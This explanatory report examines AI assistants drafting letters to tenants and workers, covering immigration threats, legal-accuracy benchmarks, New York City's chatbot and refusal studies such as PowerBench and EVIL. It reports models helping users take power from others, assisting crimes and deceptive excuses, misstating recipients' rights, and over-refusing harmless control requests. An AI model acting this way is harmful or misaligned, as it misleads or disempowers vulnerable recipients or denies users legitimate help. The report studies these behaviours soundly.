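Since July 2025, Washington law has forbidden employers to use threats about the immigration status of a worker or her family to help them violate wage and working-condition rules, and has defined a threat as a communication "whether implicit or explicit" (Nguyen, *Washington Enacts New Protections Against Workplace Coercion Based on Immigration Status*). Workers have 180 days to complain to the state, and detailed rules took effect on 6 March 2026 (Washington Retail, *State adopts rule clarifying worker protections tied to immigration related coercion*). Penalties range from $1,000 for a first violation to $10,000 for later ones, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

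New York's labour law defines retaliation to include threatening to report the immigration status of a worker or a member of her household. Colorado's Immigrant Tenant Protection Act forbids landlords to ask about a tenant's status, disclose it or threaten to disclose it.

Federal wage law protects workers from retaliation whatever their immigration status. In *Arias v. Raimondo* (2017), a federal appeals court let a dairy worker sue his employer's lawyer for retaliation. The worker had sued for unpaid overtime, and about ten weeks before the trial the lawyer asked ICE to arrest him at a deposition. Obtaining someone's labour by threatening to abuse the legal process is also a federal crime, normally punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and courts have applied this to threats of deportation.

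None of this stops ICE from arresting Marta. The hotel might have to pay her damages after she has been deported. A federal programme called DALE used to let undocumented workers involved in labour investigations seek temporary protection from deportation, but the Trump administration stopped operating it without notice, according to Uno TV's *La ley de California que protege a los trabajadores de las amenazas*. Victims of certain crimes, including extortion, can apply for a U visa if they help the authorities. The government grants at most 10,000 a year to victims themselves, and applicants typically wait years.

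### Threats that never mention immigration

A California dairy worker said his boss warned staff that anyone who took legal action against him would end up in Tijuana, according to the Los Angeles Times' *On California farms, workers say threats to deport them* (2026). The worker, who was undocumented, understood the remark and quit. Other farmworkers described employers who pointed out Border Patrol or ICE vehicles and said they could easily call the agents over.

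Written threats can be even vaguer, and some look like routine paperwork. Federal law requires employers to check every new employee's documents, normally within three business days of her first day of work. She chooses which of the acceptable documents to show. If her work permission is temporary, the employer must usually check again by the date it expires. The table shows how the same message to Marta could be lawful or a threat.

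| Message to Marta | Facts that suggest a lawful purpose | Facts that suggest a threat |
|---|---|---|
| "Please bring in your work papers by Friday." | Her permit expires on Friday, and the hotel reminds everyone whose permit is about to expire. | Nothing is about to expire, and the manager asks only her, a week after her wage claim. |
| "We should talk about your situation." | She recently asked the hotel to sponsor her for a visa. | She has asked only about her overtime. |
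| "We'll keep this private." | She has just handed in a copy of her permit, and the hotel wants nothing in return. | The message continues, "as long as we can settle the overtime between ourselves." |
| "Immigration officers will be inspecting our records." | ICE has announced an inspection, and the hotel tells all its staff within 72 hours, as California requires. | ICE has not announced an inspection. |

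To tell whether a message about immigration status is a threat, it helps most to know whether a legal duty requires the message now, whether other workers get the same one, and whether the sender links it to a claim or complaint. As with Rosa's dismissal letter, the wording alone isn't enough to decide.

Employers can also review their existing records voluntarily. California tried to stop them from re-checking current workers unless federal law required it, but a federal court blocked this rule for private employers in 2018. CalChamber's *California Labor Commissioner Issues Immigration Compliance Reminders* advises employers to use neutral criteria to choose which files to review, and to avoid appearing to target anyone or retaliate. The hotel would have trouble defending a review that covered only workers who had made wage claims.

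Landlords have less reason to raise immigration status, since they don't need to know it to collect rent or repair a boiler. In *'He Can Bury You Alive'*, Guerrero (2026) reports that tenants in East Harlem, New York, were asked about their immigration status after Donald Trump returned to office, and took the questions as intimidation by their landlord.

### Threats that reached a court

In May 2026 a Colorado court ordered a landlord, Avi Schwalb, to pay two tenants $182,900. The American Civil Liberties Union had sued him for allegedly threatening an immigrant family over their status and locking them out, according to Denver7's *Aurora landlord, contractor owes immigrant tenants $182,900 after lawsuit*. The tenants may have trouble collecting, because Schwalb is bankrupt and in prison for unrelated crimes.

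On 20 November 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded a couple a larger sum, $7.65 million, against the landlord K3 Holdings and related companies. A former manager testified that the company's principal had suggested that employees wear fake ICE uniforms to scare Latino tenants into leaving one building. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. landlord looking to scare tenants into buyout suggested using fake ICE* (2026), the verdict was for negligence, and for harassing and retaliating against the couple over their tenant organising. The verdict doesn't establish that anyone acted on the suggestion.

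Written threats have also become evidence. In 2019 an administrative judge in New York City recommended that a landlord pay $17,000 in damages and penalties for sending a tenant messages threatening to call ICE. In a federal lawsuit in New York, an Albanian worker alleges that three days after his lawyer demanded unpaid overtime, an executive sent late-night messages threatening to report him for immigration fraud (Koo, 2026, *Exec. Threatened Immigrant Worker Over OT Claim, Suit Says*).

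None of these cases, and none of the studies below, is known to involve a threat that an AI assistant drafted.

### Whether fear of deportation stops complaints

According to The Korea Daily's *ICE threats against workers* (2026), California has received about 200 reports of immigration-related intimidation by employers since the start of 2025, compared with more than 460 during Trump's first term. That is about ten a month in both periods, more than twice the rate under President Biden. But these figures count only people who came forward, so reports could fall even as threats increase if the threats frighten more workers into silence.

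Lack of proof, as well as fear, can keep threatened workers from complaining. La Opinión's *Nos amenazan con ICE para no pagarnos* (2026) describes interviews with ten day labourers in Orange County who said employers had threatened to call ICE and then hadn't paid them. Two said they hadn't complained to the state mainly because they had no contract or other records and doubted that officials would believe them.

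Some employers dispute that such threats are common. Rob Roy, who heads a growers' association in Ventura County, told the Los Angeles Times that he hadn't heard of any in his region, and that growers had been teaching workers their rights. Marta can't safely assume that her manager is bluffing, even though a call to ICE could lead to an inspection of her employer's own hiring. In 2017 California officials said that ICE agents had twice come to labour proceedings looking for workers with claims against their employers, possibly because the employers had tipped them off (Los Angeles Times' *Officials say immigration agents showed up at labor dispute proceedings* (2017)).

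The strongest evidence on complaints comes from Secure Communities, a federal programme that began in 2008 and let immigration officers check the fingerprints of people local police had arrested. Counties joined at different times, so Grittner and Johnson (2021), in *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, could study how workplace safety changed when each county joined. At workplaces with Hispanic workers, complaints to safety regulators fell substantially but injuries rose.

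Injuries did not fall along with complaints, as they should have if workplaces had become safer. Grittner and Johnson conclude that employers probably put less effort into safety once workers were less willing to complain. Fewer complaints also make violations harder for the government to find. In an earlier version of the paper, Grittner and Johnson (2020) report that workers' complaints prompted 19% of federal safety inspections between 2006 and 2016, and 78% of the Labor Department's wage inspections in 2004.

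Pay seems to have suffered too. Workplace Justice Lab's *Driving Low-wage Immigrant Workers Out of the Labor Market Hurts Everyone* (2025), a summary of research on the same programme, reports a 127% increase in minimum wage violations against Hispanic workers. This is a relative increase, so the number of additional violations depends on how common they were before.

These studies measure the effect of immigration enforcement in general, not of threats from particular employers. They suggest that some employers benefit from workers' fear without threatening anyone. If Marta is already afraid, a vague remark about her "situation" may be enough to make her drop her claim.

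## How reliably can an assistant state the recipient's rights in a given place?

A landlord or employer who wants to write an honest letter often needs the law explained, and may leave that to the assistant. If the assistant gets the rule wrong, the recipient can lose money or a home even though nobody meant to mislead them.

### One rent increase in three cities

Suppose a landlord types on 10 January, "Tell my tenant Joel that his rent goes up from $2,000 to $2,150 on 1 March." That is an increase of 7.5% with 50 days' notice. Joel's rights depend on where the property is, but the landlord doesn't give an address.

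| Where Joel lives | Main rules | The increase |
|---|---|---|
| Houston, Texas | No cap on private rents | Probably lawful, if his lease allows it |
| Portland, Oregon | 90 days' notice and, for most buildings over 15 years old, a yearly cap of 7% plus inflation, up to 10% | Too early |
| An older building in Los Angeles | A city cap that is usually lower than the state's | Probably too high |

Even the name of a city may not be enough to tell which law applies, because "Portland" could also mean Portland, Maine, which has its own rent limits. The landlord's location is a poor guide too, since he may live in a different state from Joel. Likewise, if a company in Kansas employs someone who works from home in Colorado, Colorado's wage law will usually protect her.

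Even with the address, an assistant may not know whether a rent cap applies, because that can depend on the building's age, which the landlord may not think to mention. The caps in Oregon and Los Angeles also change with inflation. An assistant that learned last year's figure will repeat it unless it looks up the new one, just as it may still offer English landlords a Section 21 notice.

### What tests of older models found

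*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on 6,853 yes/no questions about housing law in US states and territories as of January 2021. The questions came from a database of eviction laws compiled by legally trained researchers and students. One question is whether a landlord who gives a tenant notice to leave must tell her how to fix the problem, which is the kind of information Leah needed from Victor's notice.

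| What the model had to work with | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only what it had learned in training | 48.2% correct | 58.8% correct |
| Statutes that a search system found | 71.7% | 70.3% |
| The correct statute | 78.0% | 75.3% |

From memory, GPT-4o-mini did no better than guessing, which would score about 50%. Both models did much better when given statutes. But even with the correct statute, GPT-4o-mini got more than one question in five wrong, so finding the right law was only part of the difficulty.

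*AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) reports similar results for unemployment insurance. Its benchmark, LaborBench, has 3,700 questions based on tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months compiling. On yes/no questions, models from 2024 averaged 54% from memory and 66% with statutes to consult. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 68% overall, though it reached 72% with one search method.

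Colorado and federal law use the same test for who counts as an employer, which is 20 days of employment that each fall in a different week. One of Gemini's mistakes was a small misreading of this test, taking Colorado's version to be 20 days and the federal version to be 20 weeks.

When the models could consult statutes, their scores ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas on a combined measure from 0 to 1. Statutes tended to help more in states with fewer people, perhaps because the models had seen less about those states in training. A landlord in Idaho may get a worse answer than one in California when the model answers without the statutes, and neither could tell from the wording how reliable the answer was.

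Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores don't show what an assistant can do now. They may also be a little too low. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) later used LaborBench to test STARA, a search tool designed around the structure of statutes. When checked against the law, many of STARA's apparent mistakes turned out to be correct, because the federal experts had missed provisions. Correcting these errors raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. Commercial legal research tools still did poorly on many basic questions, although their sellers advertise quick surveys of all 50 states.

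### What is known about models in 2026

No published test appears to measure how often current assistants with web search describe tenants' or workers' rights correctly. The closest evidence concerns Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three income limits in each of the 50 states and Washington, DC. The wording stayed the same except for the place, giving 153 questions.

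Claude gave another state's current limit on 10 of them (6.5%) and GPT on 25 (16.3%), with the same wrong number both times Feng asked. Feng counted only answers that belonged to another state, so neither figure is an overall error rate. Many other wrong answers looked as if they came from another state but were the right state's own limit, either from an earlier year or calculated differently.

A letter with last year's notice period can do as much harm as one with a neighbouring state's. Medicaid limits and notice periods both vary by state and change over time, so similar mistakes seem likely with notice periods. Feng named the state in every question, which is also worrying because it means an assistant that asks Joel's landlord for the address may still give the rule for somewhere else.

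In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) sorted the questions that Zheng and colleagues had used into 226 groups, each consisting of one question asked about every jurisdiction. In 183 of the groups, the answer depends on the jurisdiction. An assistant that understood how evictions generally work would still get many of these questions wrong.

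Heimann and Jacob then measured whether a model could distinguish the "yes" states from the "no" states within a group. On their scale, 1 means the model always ranks a "yes" state above a "no" state, and 0.5 is chance. Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a small model from 2026, scored 0.56 on one set of states and 0.54 on another. After the researchers trained it on 1,176 facts from the first set, it reached 0.77 on that set with their best method but only 0.60 on the other states, so training on some states' laws helped little with others.

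The model had not yet been trained to act as an assistant and was far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude. The researchers also built the training set from questions the model was unsure about, which may have lowered its starting score. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a leading assistant is wrong. But it suggests that a model has to learn or look up the rules for each place, because it can't work them out from general principles.

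### Whether chatbots ask for the missing facts

A lawyer who didn't know where Joel lived would ask. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that chatbots reliably do the same. The audit, published in November, tested 23 models using 65 court cases in which someone without a licence had given legal advice. The researchers played the person in need of help in each case and sent three requests in a row. Of 26,910 replies, 58.4% contained the kind of advice that courts reserve for lawyers, and newer models gave it more often.

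The audit didn't score whether the advice was correct. But four lawyers each read ten of the conversations, and lawyers in every field complained that the chatbots had failed to ask for necessary facts. They also criticised the chatbots for accepting the user's view of the problem. When a homeowner asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several chatbots explained how without asking whether she could afford to keep the house.

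Half of the conversations named the user's location. Naming it made 21 of the 23 models more likely to give advice, typically by about four percentage points. The extra advice would be sensible if the models knew the local law well, but Feng's results suggest they sometimes don't.

Escher and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Pro whether shouting "I resign" at a manager counts as resigning. The question didn't name a place, and the answer began, "Assuming you're in California". Stating the assumption was helpful, because a user in Ohio would see that the answer might not apply to her. If a manager had asked for a letter to the worker instead, the assistant could easily have stated the assumption in the chat and put only the conclusion in the letter.

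All of the users in this audit wanted help with their own problems, so the audit can't show whether an assistant would ask more or fewer questions when an employer or landlord requests a letter.

### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners that misstated other people's rights. The chatbot used Microsoft's AI technology, and the city promised reliable information from more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024, The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, published some of the chatbot's answers.

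The chatbot said that landlords did not have to accept tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a form of federal rent assistance. City law forbids landlords from rejecting tenants because of how they pay, with a narrow exception for some small buildings. The chatbot also said that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, which is illegal. This error may come from a rule that lets employers in some jobs count tips towards the minimum wage, but the reporters could see only the chatbot's answers, not how it produced them.

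Eric Adams, then mayor, admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, arguing that problems were normal in a trial of new technology. The city added stronger warnings, including one that the answers were not legal advice. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said he would end it to save money. The city then took it down.

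The reporters chose their questions to look for mistakes, so their examples don't show how often the chatbot was wrong. The models it ran on were also much weaker than those of 2026. But the chatbot could draw on a collection of official pages and dealt with only one city, which should have made its task easier than a general assistant's.

Landlords and employers used the chatbot, but its mistakes could hurt tenants with vouchers and waiters who earned tips. A landlord who wanted to refuse vouchers had little reason to question an answer that allowed it. A tenant who then received a polite refusal couldn't know that it was based on a chatbot's mistake.

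### How many of 1,000 letters would be wrong

Suppose 1,000 landlords each ask an assistant for a letter that includes one statement about the tenant's rights, and the assistant gets 10% of these statements wrong, which gives 100 wrong drafts. The 10% is an assumption to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose also that the assistant isn't biased, so half of the errors favour the landlord and half favour the tenant.

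Landlords will probably catch errors that hurt them more often than errors that help them. A landlord who expects to wait 14 days will probably look up the rule if the draft says 60, but may send the draft without checking if it says three. In the table, we assume that landlords catch 60% of the errors that hurt them and 10% of those that help them, and that tenants catch 20% of the errors that hurt them.

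| | Errors that favour the landlord | Errors that favour the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| In the drafts | 50 | 50 |
| Corrected by the landlord | 5 | 30 |
| In the letters sent | 45 | 20 |
| Challenged by the tenant | 9 | 0 |
| Never challenged | 36 | 20 |

The assistant made as many mistakes in the landlord's favour as in the tenant's, but 45 of the 65 wrong letters sent favoured the landlord. Even after some tenants objected, 36 tenants were left with a false belief about their rights that could harm them. A more accurate assistant would lower all of these numbers. If it were wrong 2% of the time, about seven tenants would be left with such a belief, but most of the wrong letters sent would still favour the landlord.

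The low figure for tenants is a guess, but it fits Furth-Matzkin's finding that a void clause made people less likely to look up the law. Tenants who leave or pay also don't report the error, so neither the landlord nor the company that runs the assistant learns of it.

Real letters often contain more than one statement about the law. If a letter gives a notice period, a late fee and a rule on deposits, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. About 271 of the 1,000 drafts would then contain at least one error. Errors probably cluster, because an assistant that applies the wrong state's law may get all three statements wrong. In that case, fewer letters would be faulty, but each faulty letter would contain more errors on average.

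### Ways to write when the law is uncertain

An assistant that isn't sure of the law can still help Joel's landlord in at least four ways, which guard against different mistakes.

| Method | How it would work for Joel | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the place | "Which city and state is the flat in, and roughly how old is the building?" | The assistant may have the wrong rule for that place. |
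| Search and cite | "Oregon law (ORS 90.323) requires at least 90 days' notice of this increase." | It may misread the statute or overlook a city rule. |
| Leave out the legal claim | "I'd like to raise the rent to $2,150. Could we talk about it this week?" | Joel may not learn about a right he has. |
| Point to advice | "You can ask a local tenants' advice service about this before you reply." | Joel may not find help in time. |

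Asking the landlord where the property is takes a few seconds, prevents the most basic errors and helps the assistant decide what to search for. But the landlord may not know which facts matter, so asking how old the building is helps more than asking for "any relevant details".

Searching made a large difference in the older tests, and STARA's 92% suggests that a well-designed search can do even better. Searching is also the only one of the four that can catch a recent change in the law. A citation lets Joel check the claim himself. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (2026), a study of tenancy law in Ontario, uses correct citation as its main measure of quality, on the grounds that tenants and landlords need the provision that governs their case more than they need fluent prose.

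However, a citation is weaker evidence than it looks. When Hariri and Ho checked 30 answers by hand, the model picked the right provision in 73% of them, and even with the right provision, its answer was correct only 79% of the time. *Place Matters* (2025) compared three models' answers to legal questions from different places, including Los Angeles and London. Only 0.5% of the answers named a nonexistent law. The other errors were nonexistent section numbers or false summaries of real laws.

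Joel might therefore look up the statute, see that it exists and trust an incorrect summary. Quoting the sentence that contains the rule would help more than the section number alone, as would a link to the official text and the date the assistant read it.

Leaving out the legal claim works best in letters that don't need one. A landlord can write that April's rent of $1,800 hasn't arrived and ask the tenant to call by Friday, without mentioning eviction law. It works less well for a rent increase. "Your rent will be $2,150 from 1 March" doesn't mention the law, but Joel will assume that his landlord is allowed to charge that amount from that date. The version in the table avoids this by presenting the increase as a proposal that Joel can discuss.

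Some documents, such as Victor's notice to Leah, have to describe the recipient's rights, so leaving the law out would make them defective. For these, a current official form is safer than any of the four methods.

A vague sentence about rights is worse than either stating the correct rule or saying nothing. A draft might tell a recipient that they "may have certain rights depending on the circumstances", which is true everywhere and tells them nothing. If the statute requires 90 days' notice, the circumstances hardly matter. The grading instructions in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), a study of how to train models for legal questions, count "It depends on the facts" as incorrect if the correct answer is "Yes, if the claimant files within thirty days."

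When the uncertainty is about a deadline, the landlord can sometimes avoid it by giving more time than any likely rule requires. Ninety days' notice would be long enough in all three of the cities above. It would cost him up to two months of the rent increase, $300 in Joel's case, and it wouldn't help in Los Angeles if the increase itself is larger than the law allows.

A sentence telling Joel where to get advice is useful with any of the other methods, because it doesn't depend on the assistant having the right rule. It should be neutral, without suggesting that he is in trouble or that the landlord is wrong. It can't make up for a false deadline in the letter, though, because Joel may act on the deadline before he finds anyone to ask.

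### Why a disclaimer in the chat doesn't protect the recipient

Assistants often add a line such as "This is general information, so check your local law" above or below the draft. If the landlord copies only the letter into an email, the tenant receives a confident statement of their rights with no sign that it is uncertain.

The warning can still help if it prompts the landlord to check, but he has the least reason to check when an error is in his favour. If he asks for a draft and then for a friendlier version, the second reply may also omit the warning. In the audit by Escher and colleagues, 22 of the 23 models suggested a lawyer or legal aid less often in their second reply than in their first, with a typical fall of 12.6 percentage points.

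Copying the disclaimer into the letter wouldn't solve the problem. Joel would read "This letter is not legal advice" and know not to rely on the letter, but he wouldn't know which sentence might be wrong or what the true rule is. He would still have to decide whether to pay the extra $150, and he might pay only because he is afraid of losing the flat.

A gap in the draft is harder to ignore. If the assistant writes "[notice period: confirm for the city where the flat is]" instead of a number, the landlord has to fill it in before he can send a finished letter. He might guess the number, but he will know it is a guess.

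The assistant should state any remaining assumption in the letter, where the recipient can see it. The sentence "I am giving you 90 days' notice because the flat is in Oregon" would let Joel notice the mistake if he lives across the river in Washington. If the assistant states the assumption only in the chat, Joel has to rely on his landlord to notice the mistake and choose to act on it.

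## Do current models help with such requests, and do they notice who holds the power?

Joel's landlord wanted an accurate letter and could have got a wrong one by accident. But Rosa's manager asked for false warnings about her lateness, and whether he gets them depends on how willing the assistant is to write them. Three recent studies measured how often models help people take power from others, commit crimes or cheat. None focused on letters to workers, tenants or debtors, so they are only indirect evidence of how an assistant would answer the manager.

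### Why a model may help too readily

A company first trains a language model to predict text, then trains it further to act as an assistant. Much of this second stage relies on people's approval. Typically, the model writes several replies to the same request, and a person, called a rater, picks the best one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which replies raters will like, and the company trains the assistant to write replies that this second model scores highly. Companies can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users.

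Suppose Nadia's manager asks the assistant for an email denying her overtime, and it offers him two replies. One is a warm, finished email. The other begins by warning him that the shop may owe her $12,000 a year. He may well prefer the first. Nadia would prefer the second, but she doesn't see either reply, so she can't rate them. If he clicks thumbs-up, the AI company learns only that he was satisfied.

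Raters who work for the company have no stake in the dispute, and their instructions may tell them to mark down false or harmful replies. But they can only do this if they realise that the email misstates the law, and many won't know the overtime rules. Companies also train models to refuse dangerous requests, so approval is not the only influence on what an assistant does.

Harmful requests from employers and landlords are also hard to tell from routine office work. A request like "Write a short, polite warning to Rosa about her lateness" is usually harmless, and when it isn't, the wording doesn't show it, as it would if someone asked how to make a nerve agent. A model that helps every manager who asks for such a warning will be right most of the time, so the exceptions are easy to miss in training.

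### How often models refuse to help someone gain power

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, October 2026) reports how 24 models, half from US companies and half from Chinese ones, answered 576 requests for help with shifting power. Language models wrote the requests to the researchers' specifications. In each, a user describes a situation in about 95 words and asks for an explanation, a plan or a draft.

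The researchers define power as a person's capacity to get the outcomes they want, and sort the requests by who would gain power and who would lose it. They also tested 192 control requests that shift no power but that models often refuse for other reasons. In one, a researcher facing a deadline wants to take more than the prescribed dose of a medicine. The other workplace examples in the table are invented.

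| Type of request | Example | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment: the user gains power and nobody loses any | "Help me earn a qualification that would get me better-paid shifts." | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment: someone else loses power and the user gains none | "Help me get the night manager's control of the rota abolished." | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing: the user takes power from someone else | "Help me take over the night manager's job." | 23.6% |
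| Control: nobody's power changes | "Help me plan a higher dose than my doctor prescribed." | 20.3% |

A reply counted as a refusal if it gave no significant help towards what the user wanted. Help that came with warnings still counted as help. An AI model judged the replies and agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of a sample of 60.

Excluding the control, all 24 models refused power grabs most often and self-empowerment least often. On average, they refused power grabs six percentage points more often than the other two types added together. Martorell and colleagues suggest that models may object to giving power to someone who is willing to take it from others.

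This result counts against the simplest version of the approval explanation, because a model that had learned only to please the user would have no reason to refuse more often when the user stood to gain. Still, the models helped with about three in four power grabs.

Some requests from landlords and employers would fit these categories. If Victor evicts Leah, he regains control of the flat she occupies, which makes his request a power grab. When Rosa's manager dismisses her, she loses her job but he doesn't take it, so his request is closer to disempowerment. The fit is rough, because an employer who dismisses a troublesome worker may also gain control over the others.

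The average hides large differences between models.

| Model | Disempowerment refused | Power grabs refused | Control refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 46.4% | 53.1% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.5% | 28.6% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.8% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.1% | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.5% | 2.6% | 2.1% |

Gemini often helped with requests that Grok refused. Models that refused one type of request more often also tended to refuse the other types more often, including the control. Much of the difference between models therefore seems to come from how cautious they are in general, rather than from a particular concern about power.

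A high refusal rate isn't necessarily a good result. PowerBench's requests name no unlawful methods, and some have an obviously fair purpose. In one, a member of a campus welfare board wants to end a laboratory's standing priority for rehabilitation appointments, which makes everyone else wait longer. Similarly, a model that refused to help Victor with a lawful notice over unpaid rent would leave him to write it alone and risk the mistakes that landlords make in such notices.

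### One person gets less protection than a society

Models refused 13.8% of requests to help with power grabs when one person would lose power and 41.3% when a whole society would. They refused only slightly more often for a group than for an individual. When requests about health were excluded, the refusal rates were 11.9% for one person, 14.9% for a group and 38.7% for a society.

When the chair of a national records commission wanted to take over a citizens' assembly's authority to settle disputed facts, 18 of the 24 models refused to help. Only one refused when a senior partner at an architecture firm asked for a speech arguing that he should replace the managing partner. The speech is an ordinary request, so helping him seems right. But Rosa's dismissal and Leah's eviction also affect one person each, and they too can look like private business.

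PowerBench gives only weak evidence that models consider how powerful the user already is. Each request describes the user as a newcomer, an established figure or someone already dominant. The user's standing made no detectable difference to refusals within any of the three types of power-shifting request. Across the three types combined, each step up in standing raised the odds of refusal by about 36%. If a newcomer had a 10% chance of being refused, a dominant user making a comparable request would have about a 17% chance.

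The true figure behind the 36% estimate could be anywhere from 3% to 81%. For disempowerment alone, the estimate went the other way, with slightly fewer refusals for more powerful users, though this could easily be chance. For power grabs, the number of people who would lose power clearly mattered more than the user's standing.

PowerBench rates the user's standing without comparing it with the other person's, so even a firm result here would not show that models notice power asymmetry. The architect counts as dominant although the managing partner outranks him. A first-time landlord with a single flat might count as a newcomer although he can evict his tenant. The requests for newcomers and dominant users also describe different situations, which makes a modest effect of standing harder to detect.

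Martorell and colleagues used a better method to test whether models treat AI agents differently from people. They rewrote the same requests to make the user an AI agent, changing only what that required. The refusal rate for power grabs against one person rose from 11.9% to 22.3%. Ten models refused to write the speech for the managing partner's job when the user was an AI agent, compared with one when the user was a person. Models therefore respond to who is asking when the request makes it plain. The same method could show whether they treat a landlord differently from a tenant.

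### Requests about work and legal rights

Models refused requests set in a workplace about as often as the average request. But for requests about *legal standing*, which covers rights, legal protections and contracts, the odds of refusal were about 2.6 times those for an average subject.

That result may not apply to someone like Leah, whose legal rights are at stake. When PowerBench examined each type of request separately, legal standing made a clear difference only in self-empowerment, where nobody loses anything. The models may be wary of giving legal advice, whether or not anyone else's rights are at risk. Each type included only a third of the requests, so PowerBench could also have missed a moderate effect on power grabs or disempowerment.

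### What the refusal rates leave out

Models might resist a request for an openly unlawful letter more than they resisted the requests in PowerBench. If Victor asked for a letter telling Leah to "leave in three days or be locked out", a model might refuse because he had named a method that no court would allow. A request for just "a letter that gets her out quickly" would be much more like those in PowerBench, and would leave the model to choose the method.

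The researchers also switched off *reasoning*, the step in which a model works through a problem before it answers. When they switched it on for eight of the models, the odds of refusal fell on average to about a third of their earlier level, and to about a fifth with more reasoning. With more reasoning, Grok's refusals of power grabs fell by 41 percentage points, to about 12%, while three other models barely changed. Many assistants now reason by default, so PowerBench's main figures may overstate how often assistants refuse in practice. Some of the lost refusals may have been unnecessary, though, and a reasoning model might also be better at spotting a false claim in a letter.

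Each user in PowerBench also sends only one message. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, got a discouraging answer from ChatGPT, kept asking, and ended up with a strategy. A test that stopped at the discouraging answer would have missed the harmful part of the conversation.

Refusal rates also don't show what the help contained. If Nadia's manager asked for the overtime email, a model could write the false version or correct him and draft an accurate one. The first would count as help under PowerBench's rules, and the second might too, though they would affect Nadia very differently. The researchers did ask their AI judge to mark harmful replies, but it found none in the sample of 60, while a majority of the human annotators marked six, so the researchers left the judge's harm ratings out of their results.

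### Requests to help with a crime

Some employers and landlords ask for help with crimes, such as threatening to report Marta to the immigration authorities unless she drops her wage claim. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 5,747 requests connected with crimes. Its benchmark, EVIL, covers 269 types of offence from Chinese and US court cases.

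The researchers used a language model to turn each judgment into a first-person account, for example by someone who smuggles rice. They then paired each account with one of 50 unlawful aims, such as getting help with the crime or finding an excuse for it afterwards.

Each reply was scored in three ways. The safety rate is the share of replies that gave no help with the unlawful aim. The responsibility rate is the share that included a suitable warning or better guidance. The credibility rate is the share that correctly identified the kind of legal risk. The table shows six models' results on the US cases.

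| Model | Safety | Responsibility | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.9% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| o3-mini | 71.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 60.0% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.2% | 57.7% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 23.6% | 14.9% |
| Magistral | 25.1% | 17.1% | 17.7% |

GPT-4o helped in more than two cases out of five, and did about as badly on the Chinese cases. Llama 3.1 helped least often but almost never gave a warning or useful guidance. If Victor asked such a model for a lockout letter, it would probably refuse without telling him that he needs a court order, and he might then write the letter himself. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped with more of the crimes but was far more likely to explain the risk, so a user who didn't know the law might have been better off with it.

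The models helped less with severe crimes, especially violent ones, than with common, less extreme offences such as illegal gambling and disorderly conduct. This fits the idea that everyday wrongdoing is harder for a model to recognise. The models also helped more when the aim involved a deceptive justification. A manager who wants a false reason for dismissing Rosa is making a similar request, although it usually wouldn't involve a crime.

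Wang and colleagues also added details about the user, and found that models were more likely to help people in lower-prestige occupations with unlawful requests. PowerBench's pooled result similarly showed slightly fewer refusals for less powerful users. But neither result shows that models protect the weaker side in a dispute. A cleaner who gets help with a crime may end up in court, and Wang and colleagues treat this as a harm to disadvantaged users.

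EVIL is a poor guide to what a current assistant would do. Newer models have replaced those in the table, and the benchmark covers crimes, while most breaches of labour, housing and debt law are civil matters. Changing Leah's locks would be a crime, but sending her a letter with the wrong notice period usually wouldn't be, and neither would sending Maya an empty threat to sue over her dental bill. A model that refuses to help with a burglary could still write either message.

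The researchers also tested whether more safety training would help. Training models to imitate sample answers from several widely used datasets made them less safe. Training them on pairs of better and worse answers worked somewhat better, but improved safety only slightly overall. This second method resembles training on raters' choices, so learning from preferences doesn't have to make a model more compliant. The result depends on which answers people compare and which they prefer. If the examples contain no false letters to tenants, a model may learn little about refusing to write them.

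### Asking a machine to cheat

A manager who wants a dishonest letter could ask a colleague to write it instead of a model. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compares how people and models respond to dishonest instructions. The paper covers 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants.

In the first experiments, participants watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so someone who rolled a 2 could earn four extra cents by reporting a 6. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others gave the job to a simple machine.

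| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data for training the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they didn't have to spell out the lie. A manager who types "Say that Rosa was late on 3 March, though she wasn't" has to admit to himself that he is lying. If he types "Write whatever will get Rosa out by the end of the month", he can leave the assistant to invent the late arrival, and he can tell himself he never asked for a lie.

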